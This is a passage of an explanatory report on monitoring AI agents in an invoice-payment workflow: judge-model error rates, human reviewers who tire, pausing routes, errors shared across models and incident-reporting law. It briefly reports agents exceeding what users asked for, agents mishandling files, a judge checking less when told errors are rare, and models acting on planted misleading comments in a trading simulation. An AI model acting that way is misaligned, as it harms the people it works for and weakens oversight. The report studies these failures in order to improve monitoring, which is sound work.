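1. The software holds the case and repeats any automatic check that failed or didn't run.
2. If the result is still unclear, a judge model reads the trace and the document.
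3. A clerk reviews the cases that remain in doubt, and releases, corrects or stops each one.
4. If several cases share a fault, a manager pauses the route.

Some flags can skip a stage of review. If a trace has no supplier check, for example, the software can run the check itself, and a judge's opinion would add nothing.

### How many flags are right

Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a labelled set of agent runs. It detected 54.8% of the faulty runs and flagged 5.2% of the sound ones. Suppose the invoice firm has this judge read all 1,600 invoice runs a day, and 1% of them are faulty:

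| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Sound | 1,584 | 82 | 1,502 |
| All | 1,600 | 91 | 1,509 |

Only about one flag in ten points to a faulty run, because sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. A judge that caught every fault would raise that share only to 16%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 18%. The false-alarm rate is also less certain than the share of faults caught. Dubey's sample had 161 prompts, and the margin of error puts the rate between 2% and 13%, or 32 to 206 false alarms a day in this firm.

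In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), a study of legal invoices, human reviewers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, at a cost of just over $4. At that speed, reviewing 91 flags a day would take five to eight hours.

A firm with less time can set the judge's threshold to match. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do it. The firm scores *n* past runs that it knows are sound, then picks a threshold that flags *k* of them, where

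(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

and *ε* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 499 sound runs and a limit of 2%, the threshold may flag at most nine. The firm would then get about 32 false alarms a day or fewer on average, as long as new invoices resemble the old ones.

This method can't make up for a weak score. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to maths problems, allowing about 30% false alarms. They caught over 90% of the wrong solutions using scores from a separate checking model, but about half using scores from the first model's own word probabilities. The quality of the score also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

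### Adding a second check

Suppose the firm adds a second judge with the same two error rates. The result depends on how the firm combines the verdicts, and on whether the judges make their mistakes independently:

| Which runs go to a clerk | Faulty | Sound | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first judge | 9 | 82 | 10% |
| Flagged by both, independent mistakes | 5 | 4 | 53% |
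| Flagged by either, independent mistakes | 13 | 160 | 7% |
| Flagged by both, identical mistakes | 9 | 82 | 10% |

Requiring both judges to flag a run cuts the clerks' work by nine-tenths but misses four of the nine faults. Accepting a flag from either judge catches four more faults but nearly doubles the work. Adding a second judge makes no difference if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

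Judge models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*n*(eff) = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *φ* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would have agreed on a wrong verdict less than once. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Many of the questions were ones that people also disagree about, so judges of invoices might be more independent than this.

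Results were similar on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Passing doubtful cases to larger models may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three larger models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a cheap judge had made with high confidence.

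Pooling can still find more faults if the firm acts on any judge's flag. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how much extra work pooling would create for the people reading the reports. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. This is another reason to use written rules, rather than AI judges, to detect skipped checks.

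A second check is most useful if it works differently from the first. Dubey's judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which someone had corrupted the information the agent received. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same set of runs, but did much worse on corrupted content in some other sets. A firm would therefore have to plant such faults in its own workflow to find out which check catches them.

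The firm could save money by calling the judge only when the monitor finds something suspicious. Dubey simulated this with an assumed judge that detected 90% of faults with 2% false alarms. The arrangement caught 82% of the faults that a judge checking every step would catch, using 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, that share was only 43%.

A judge's instructions also affect how thoroughly it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs written by another model and could look up the original figures. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, Claude made about seven fewer lookups per brief. It caught a third of the planted errors with a single lookup, and more as the number of lookups rose. An invoice firm should therefore tell the judge which figures to look up, and shouldn't mention that 99% of invoices are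 fine.

### Rerunning a failed case

Some flagged cases don't need a person, because the model can correct them on a second attempt. Dubey took 55 runs that had really failed, rolled each back to the last step at which the agent gathered facts, and ran it again from there with different instructions:

| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (plain resampling) | 16% |
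| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check that failed, with the values | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed, without values | 45% |

Plain resampling measures how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. Only the 45% result is clearly better than luck after correcting for the number of methods tried. The agent didn't seem to need the answer, because the message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases and did no better than the name of the check alone. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%.

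No correct run got worse, because the checks had flagged no correct runs. Rerunning would be riskier with a judge that raises many false alarms. If the invoice firm reran all 91 flagged invoices, it could expect to rescue four of the nine faulty ones. If rerunning also spoiled 5% of the 82 sound ones, the firm would lose about four of those and have no net gain. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a net loss in one set of 100 tasks, where intervening rescued 7 runs and broke 11 that would have succeeded.

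A rerun also can't repair a broken tool. In Dubey's smaller live test, rerunning fixed four of five cases of goal drift, but agents that were looping or dealing with a failing tool got the same bad results again. The best response in those cases was to end the run early and pass it on. A rerun is safe only before the payment, because afterwards it could pay the supplier twice unless the payment system refuses a second payment with the same case number.

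### How well people review

The clerk is supposed to catch what the software can't, but people find rare faults hard to spot. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, about the same as the share of the invoice firm's flags that were correct, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because a vote helps only if most people are right. The judge had flagged nine of that day's 16 faulty invoices, and if clerks did as badly as the students, they would find four or five of those nine.

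Reviewers' performance can also fall during a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who is responsible for a payment.

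Hospitals have had the same problem with prescription warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new version better.

Sending every action to a reviewer who tires could be worse than sending fewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked all the agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and the result follows from the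 assumed decline in reliability.

Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who approved every action separately let through 40% of the actions that overstepped the request. Another group first wrote rules about what to allow, which cut the approval requests from 18 to about 11, but this group let through 60% of those actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the ones that got through.

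Reviewers may miss defects without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Time spent averaged 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for the others, which made it a better guide than confidence.

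People may also trust an AI system more than a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers in Greece schoolwork with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some that the grade came from a teacher and others that it came from an AI system. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the two groups, more than 1,300 teachers in all, corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but that teachers were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. A clerk might likewise take a strict decision by the model, such as rejecting a valid invoice, as a sign of care.

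The evidence on over-trust is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Over-trust was weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is encouraging for accounts departments. But expertise doesn't fully protect against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%.

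### Making human review work better

A clerk should get evidence that is quick to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases about unpaid debts and found that an assistant that cited passages in the case file made reviewers more accurate and 24–34% faster. For an invoice, the screen could show the failed check, the relevant part of the document and the supplier's register entry side by side. Uninformative requests have the opposite effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

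The screen should hide the judge's verdict until the clerk has decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order, along with auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from an approval. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices paid would be a poor choice.

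The firm can also plant faulty invoices among the real ones, with payment blocked, and count how many the clerks catch. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* suggests sharing the results anonymously with the team. Planted faults may sharpen attention only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. The samples were small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

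Planted cases can also correct people's expectations. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, where 20% of the images showed a cancerous cell and some images came with feedback on the right answer. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

Clerks should also look at some unflagged invoices, because seven of the day's 16 faults are among them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for US food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 25.

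### Holding one case or pausing a route

Whether to hold a flagged invoice depends on how much money the firm could lose for good. Suppose a review costs €4, one flag in ten is right, and clerks catch about half of the real faults. Roughly one review in 21 then prevents a loss, so each loss prevented costs about €85. Holding an invoice is worthwhile only if the firm would permanently lose more than that. If the firm usually recovers 80% of the money it pays by mistake, the invoice has to be for more than about €425. That minimum should be higher if a delay means a late fee or a lost discount.

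If clerks have time for only 60 of the 91 flags a day, the backlog grows by 31 a day. They should start with the invoices where the chance of a fault and the possible loss are highest, and the firm should decide in advance what happens to the rest. It could release small invoices from long-standing suppliers after two days, but require a review before any payment to a new bank account.

A pause makes sense when the alarm points to a cause that will affect the next cases too:

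| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge doubts the amount on one invoice | Hold that invoice |
| One payment request lacks a supplier check | Block the payment and run the check |
| The supplier register approves a supplier known to be inactive | Pause all automatic payments |
| The model sends more large invoices to automatic payment | Pause automatic payments above €5,000 |
| The model sends more small invoices to managers | Keep the route open and look for the cause |

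In the last case the firm loses only managers' time and has no money to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar argument from Microsoft, that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

An automatic pause needs a trigger that suits the workflow. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the invoice firm paused payments after three flagged invoices in a row, the judge's ordinary flags would cause a pause by chance about every four days. A broken rule is a better trigger because it produces far fewer false alarms.

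### What happens during a pause

Pausing a route stops a lot of correct work. After the model update in the previous section, the firm made 992 automatic payments a day. Sending them all to clerks would take 53 to 87 hours a day at the speeds in *Better Bill GPT*. But the extra payments were all for invoices above €5,000, so the firm could send clerks only the 152 automatic payments a day in that group, which would take 8 to 13 hours. The firm could also return to the previous dated version of the model without extra clerks, if the provider still offers it.

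The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If the supplier register is returning wrong data, both the old model version and a clerk who consults the same register will receive it. The clerk would have to phone the supplier or use an earlier copy of the register.

*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from the cloud vendor Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a sequence for isolating an agent. The software first saves the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations. It then withdraws the agent's access rights, because a stopped agent could otherwise restart with the same permissions. Finally, it notifies the workflows that depend on the agent so that they can switch to a fallback. AWS also advises requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return and testing the procedure every quarter. The guidance includes no measurements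 of how well the sequence works.

The model's right to make payments is the most urgent one for the invoice firm to withdraw. The model could keep reading invoices and proposing routes while clerks make the payments, and its proposals would also show whether a repair has worked. The firm could then restore automatic payment, starting with small invoices.

### Finding and correcting earlier cases

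A pause protects only future cases. By the time the CUSUM alarm came on day 6, the firm had already made about 5,950 automatic payments since the change. It only needs to review those that the old version would have sent to a clerk or manager, which it can find by replaying the period's invoices on that version. In the fixed test set, 24 of 800 invoices moved to automatic payment. At that rate, about 48 a day would have moved, or 290 in six days. Reviewing 290 invoices would take 16 to 25 hours.

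The search should begin several days before the estimated start of the change. If it finds affected invoices on the earliest day, the firm should go back further.

Broken rules are easier to track down because a program can search all stored traces for them. It can find payments made without a supplier check and run the missing check now, though the register may have changed since the payment. It can also list every credit note that led to a payment. For faults that only a person can recognise, such as a plausible but wrong price, clerks need to review a sample from each week until they find the week the fault began.

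Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one did outside the firm's software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such leftover effects as a separate harm caused by errors. After the mistaken €1,200 payment on the credit note, the supplier owes the firm €2,400, because it must return that payment as well as honor the original €1,200 credit. The firm has to recover the money or deduct it from later invoices, correct its ledger and tell the supplier. It may also have to report some errors to an authority.

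The firm should then remove the faulty runs from its baseline and add a few of them to the fixed test set.

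## Detecting harm that repeats across many cases and firms

An AI model that misreads a supplier's invoice will probably do so again next month, and the same model may make the same mistake at every other company that buys from that supplier. A fault too small for any single firm to notice can therefore affect a large number of cases. Clerks' mistakes are less likely to repeat in this way, because one clerk may correctly read an invoice that another misreads.

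### How many cases a fault affects

A simple formula gives the size of the damage:

harmed cases = volume × fault rate × detection delay

Volume is the number of cases a day, the fault rate is the share of those cases that the fault harms, and the delay is measured in days. Suppose an update makes the invoice firm's model copy the wrong bank account from 0.5% of its 1,600 daily invoices, and nobody corrects the mistake before payment. The fault then harms eight cases a day.

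| How the fault comes to light | Delay | Harmed invoices, one firm | Harmed invoices, 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares each account number with the supplier register | 1 day | 8 | 800 |
| Unpaid suppliers complain | 7 days | 56 | 5,600 |
| An audit finds the wrong payments | 36 days | 288 | 28,800 |

The delay should include the time it takes to stop the payments, because an alarm that nobody reads until Monday doesn't stop the weekend's payments. If the fault rate changes from day to day, the firm has to calculate each day separately and add the results.

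Smaller faults also take longer to detect, and they can do more damage as a result. At the invoice firm, a two-point rise in the share of automatic payments leads to about 180 extra payments before the CUSUM raises an alarm. A one-point rise adds half as many extra payments a day, but the CUSUM takes so much longer to detect it that the total reaches 400.

### Shared errors between models

Firms that use different models may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' errors match, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the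 other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm would have gained almost nothing by keeping one as a backup for the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

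Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, or a wrong option is especially tempting, good models will tend to choose the same answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, questions like these account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have been left out. The 20% shows how closely the models' decisions agreed, but it doesn't measure error, because many of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit. Similarly, if a supplier uses an unusual invoice template, most of its customers' systems could misread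 it.

Models can also respond in the same way to bad information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. It compared the part of each model's trades that couldn't be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. This part matched more closely between more capable models, and coming from the same provider made no clear difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's significance levels suggest.

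If *N* agents have remainders with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In this experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

Ross and colleagues then replaced the random traders in a simulated market with copies of one model. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of traders rose. In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether models follow bad instructions.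 Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same happens outside finance.

The nearest equivalent in accounts work would be a database of supplier bank accounts that many firms share. If it contained a forged account number, every firm's model could check the supplier, find a match and pay the forger, and none of the traces would show a skipped check.

### The case for a single system

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions some objections to using one algorithm everywhere. The best-known is that anyone the algorithm rejects will be shut out of every opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. Once the first firm has hired its favourite candidate, the next firm has to hire someone else, so about the same number of people end up without a job. Kim and colleagues counted who gets an interview,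 but Hedden and Raghavan give this little weight because an interview that doesn't lead to a job is usually of little benefit.

Hedden and Raghavan think the objection that a single algorithm wastes information is stronger. Many independent algorithms can together draw on more information than one, and an unfamiliar candidate is more likely to get a chance from them. A single system that combined them all could do as well or better, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure anyone could build it in practice.

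Their reply about exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of places, which is roughly true of hiring, lending and college admissions. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. Invoices are different because wrongly rejecting one supplier's invoice doesn't send the money to another supplier, so 100 firms with the same fault would wrongly reject about 100 times as many invoices as one firm would.

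They also suggest, in an argument that applies better here, that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, because the outcomes depend directly on it rather than on the interaction of many algorithms. A fault that repeats at 100 firms affects 100 sets of figures in the same way, but if the effect is small, somebody has to combine the figures to see it.

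### Pooling figures from many firms

Suppose 100 firms like the invoice firm use the same model, and an update raises each firm's share of automatic payments from 60% to 60.2%. Each firm then makes about three more automatic payments a day. The rise is 0.16 standard deviations of the daily share, so it is hidden by ordinary daily variation. The CUSUM that caught the two-point rise would need about 880 days on average to catch this one. Even a CUSUM designed for such a small shift, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about seven months.

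Together, the firms handle 160,000 invoices a day. The standard deviation of their combined share is

√(0.6 × 0.4/160,000) = 0.0012

or 0.12 percentage points. The rise of 0.2 points is now 1.6 standard deviations, the same as a two-point rise at one firm, and the original CUSUM catches it in less than a week.

| Firms that pool their figures | Size of the rise in standard deviations | Average time to the alarm | Extra automatic payments at all 100 firms by then |
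|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 880 days | 280,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 92 days | 29,000 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 25 days | 8,000 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 5 or 6 days | 1,800 |

The last column assumes that whoever gets the alarm warns the other firms at once. The fault affects 320 invoices a day across the 100 firms, so even the fastest alarm comes after about 1,800 extra payments, though some of these may be correct.

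The calculation assumes that the firms' workflows are comparable, that they share the fault and that their random variation is independent.

If one firm normally pays 30% of its invoices automatically and another pays 90%, their combined share will fall whenever the second firm has a quiet day. Each firm should therefore compare its share with its own baseline and contribute only the difference, measured in standard deviations. The firms should also pool each invoice size group separately, because opposite shifts in small and large invoices can cancel out.

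If only 20 of the 100 firms use the updated model, the combined share rises by 0.04 points, or 0.33 standard deviations. Pooling only those 20 firms gives a rise of 0.73 standard deviations. To pool them, firms have to report which model version they use, and a firm that logs only an alias may not know.

The most doubtful assumption is that the firms vary independently, because month-ends, public holidays and tax deadlines affect them all at once. The formula that Ross and colleagues used for traders applies here too. If the firms' daily variation has an average correlation of just 0.05, the rise at 100 firms falls from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.67, and the CUSUM takes about six weeks to detect it. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the rise can never exceed 0.73 standard deviations. Removing the shared variation would help more, for example by subtracting the usual month-end drop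 or by comparing the firms with similar ones that use a different model.

Firms can do this without sharing invoices. Each could send four items a day for each size group: the date, the model version, the number of invoices and the number that went to automatic payment.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected a small share of requests from many customers. One was a server routing fault, in which Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong kind of machine. Business routing, such as sending an invoice to a clerk, is different, but a worse answer from the wrong server could lead a customer's system to choose the wrong business route.

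On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first.

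Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. The other came from a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for the chips. This fault sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next token.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. Anthropic released a fix for the server routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of the company's own services and Google's cloud by September 16, and Amazon's cloud later.

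Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

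The invoice firm would have had little chance of noticing the first fault. Suppose it had used Sonnet 4 that August, with three model calls per invoice. If each call had a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, about 2.4% of invoices, or 38 a day, would have had at least one misrouted call. If one in ten of those invoices had switched to automatic payment, the share of invoices paid automatically would have risen by 0.24 percentage points, about as much as in the pooling example. In the worst hour, 41% of invoices would have had a misrouted call, but one hour would have had little effect on the day's figures.

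Comparing platforms would have helped find the cause. On Amazon's service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of the Sonnet 4 total, and on Google's they stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect either service. If firms had pooled their figures by platform, they would have found the decline concentrated among Anthropic's direct customers. That would have pointed to Anthropic's servers, since the model was the same everywhere.

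Complaints can be pooled in the same way as routes. Suppose each of 100 firms normally gets one complaint a week about a wrong payment, and a fault raises the average to 1.5. A single firm has a 26% chance of getting two or more complaints in an ordinary week and a 44% chance in a week with the fault, so it can learn very little from two complaints. The 100 firms together would expect 100 complaints and get about 150. The standard deviation in an ordinary week is 10, so the increase would be obvious by the end of the first week.

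### Why firms rarely share this information

Evidence of a shared fault is usually split between companies. The model provider receives requests from all its customers, but often doesn't know what they use the answers for or whether a payment turned out to be wrong. Each customer knows only its own results. A software vendor that sells the same invoice system to 100 firms is probably best placed to detect the fault, because it may have both the traces and the outcomes.

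Rao and colleagues describe information sharing about deployed AI systems as immature. Their workshop participants were unsure what a company should report to its suppliers or customers, and when. The literature they reviewed cites the lack of a central body to receive reports, as well as legal obstacles, since activity logs can contain personal data and a provider may have promised to keep its business customers' information private. Companies have little incentive to volunteer facts that make them look bad, and many treat the relevant details as trade secrets.

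Fragmented logs add to the problem because a system may run on many machines, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. This can make it unclear which of two steps in processing a single invoice came first. Daily totals are less sensitive to such delays, but the firms still have to agree on what to count. One firm might count an automatic payment when the model chooses the route, while another might count it only when the bank accepts the transfer.

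Incident databases don't fill the gap, because they collect only events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also list large-scale impacts as a gap in incident logging, because a harm can be spread over thousands of people and be invisible in any individual case. For example, three extra automatic payments a day at one firm would not be reported as an incident. The workshops and the accompanying literature review can't show how common such harms are.

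### Two cases of harm on a large scale

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports. In two of them, automated decisions harmed many people while clear warning signs were ignored. Neither involved a modern language model, but the same signs would be available in an AI-run workflow.

The first case concerns an English test that immigrants to the UK could take to prove their language skills. To catch people who had sent someone else to take the test, ETS, the company running it, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed that more than half of the flagged tests were invalid and classified the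 rest as questionable. The British government used the list of invalid results to cancel thousands of visas and began deporting people.

The 97% flag rate was the earliest signal. Either nearly everyone was cheating or the software was badly wrong, and if the rate was similar from the start, anyone who looked at the first hundred results could have asked which. A monitor that compared each month with the last would have missed the problem because 97% would have become the baseline. The reviewers' decisions were another signal. If two people examine thousands of flags and don't clear a single recording, they are probably not providing an independent check. ETS could also have tested the software on recordings from people whose identity it had confirmed in person. If the software had flagged most of those too, ten recordings would have been enough to reveal the problem.

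The second case was in Arkansas, where the state's Medicaid programme provided home care for people with disabilities. An algorithm used a health questionnaire to decide how many hours of care each person got. After the state introduced it, many people lost much of their care although their health and needs hadn't changed since the previous year. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm.

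The agency could have compared each person's new hours with the previous year's, starting with people whose answers hadn't changed. Large cuts in that group would have shown that the change came from the algorithm, just as rerunning a fixed set of old invoices can show that a model has changed. A cut could still have been a deliberate change of policy, so someone would have needed to check it against the written rules. Since 19% of cases contained errors, recalculating 20 randomly chosen cases by hand would have had a 98.5% chance of including at least one with an error. The agency received complaints without having to look for them, but had no effective way to turn them into an investigation. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI set up their own complaint procedures, with human review of contested decisions, because many people can't afford to go to court.

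### When a company has to report

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but a wave of skipped supplier checks would probably not trigger any of them.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. One aim is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises what the draft guidance counts as serious: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A large enough series of wrong payments might count as damage to property. But ordinary invoice processing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers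 areas such as hiring, individuals' credit, public benefits and migration.

The Act also has a category called a widespread infringement, which is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of individuals in several member states. The 2024 text gives providers two days to report one, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents. The invoice firm's fault would fall outside this category too, because the firm's system isn't high-risk and its suppliers are mostly companies.

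Banks and insurers have a narrower duty under the AI Act because another EU law already requires them to report major IT incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they would have to file an additional report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions. If a bank's model skipped an identity check on thousands of payments, the bank would therefore make any report under the IT rules.

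Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it probably has little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

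The amendment didn't delay Article 55, which separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. If skipped checks at many firms caused serious harm and someone traced them to a model update, the provider might have to report them. But the provider would first have to learn about the payments, and Article 55 doesn't require the invoice firm to tell it.

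The American state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include injuries or deaths after a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of conduct such as a cyberattack. If the wrong bank accounts in the first example went unnoticed for 36 days at all 100 firms, and the 28,800 payments averaged €2,000, the total would be about €58 million. That is far below the $1 billion threshold, and an honest misreading isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a 72-hour deadline and a similarly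 high threshold. Both laws apply to the developer of the model, so the invoice firm has nothing to report under either.

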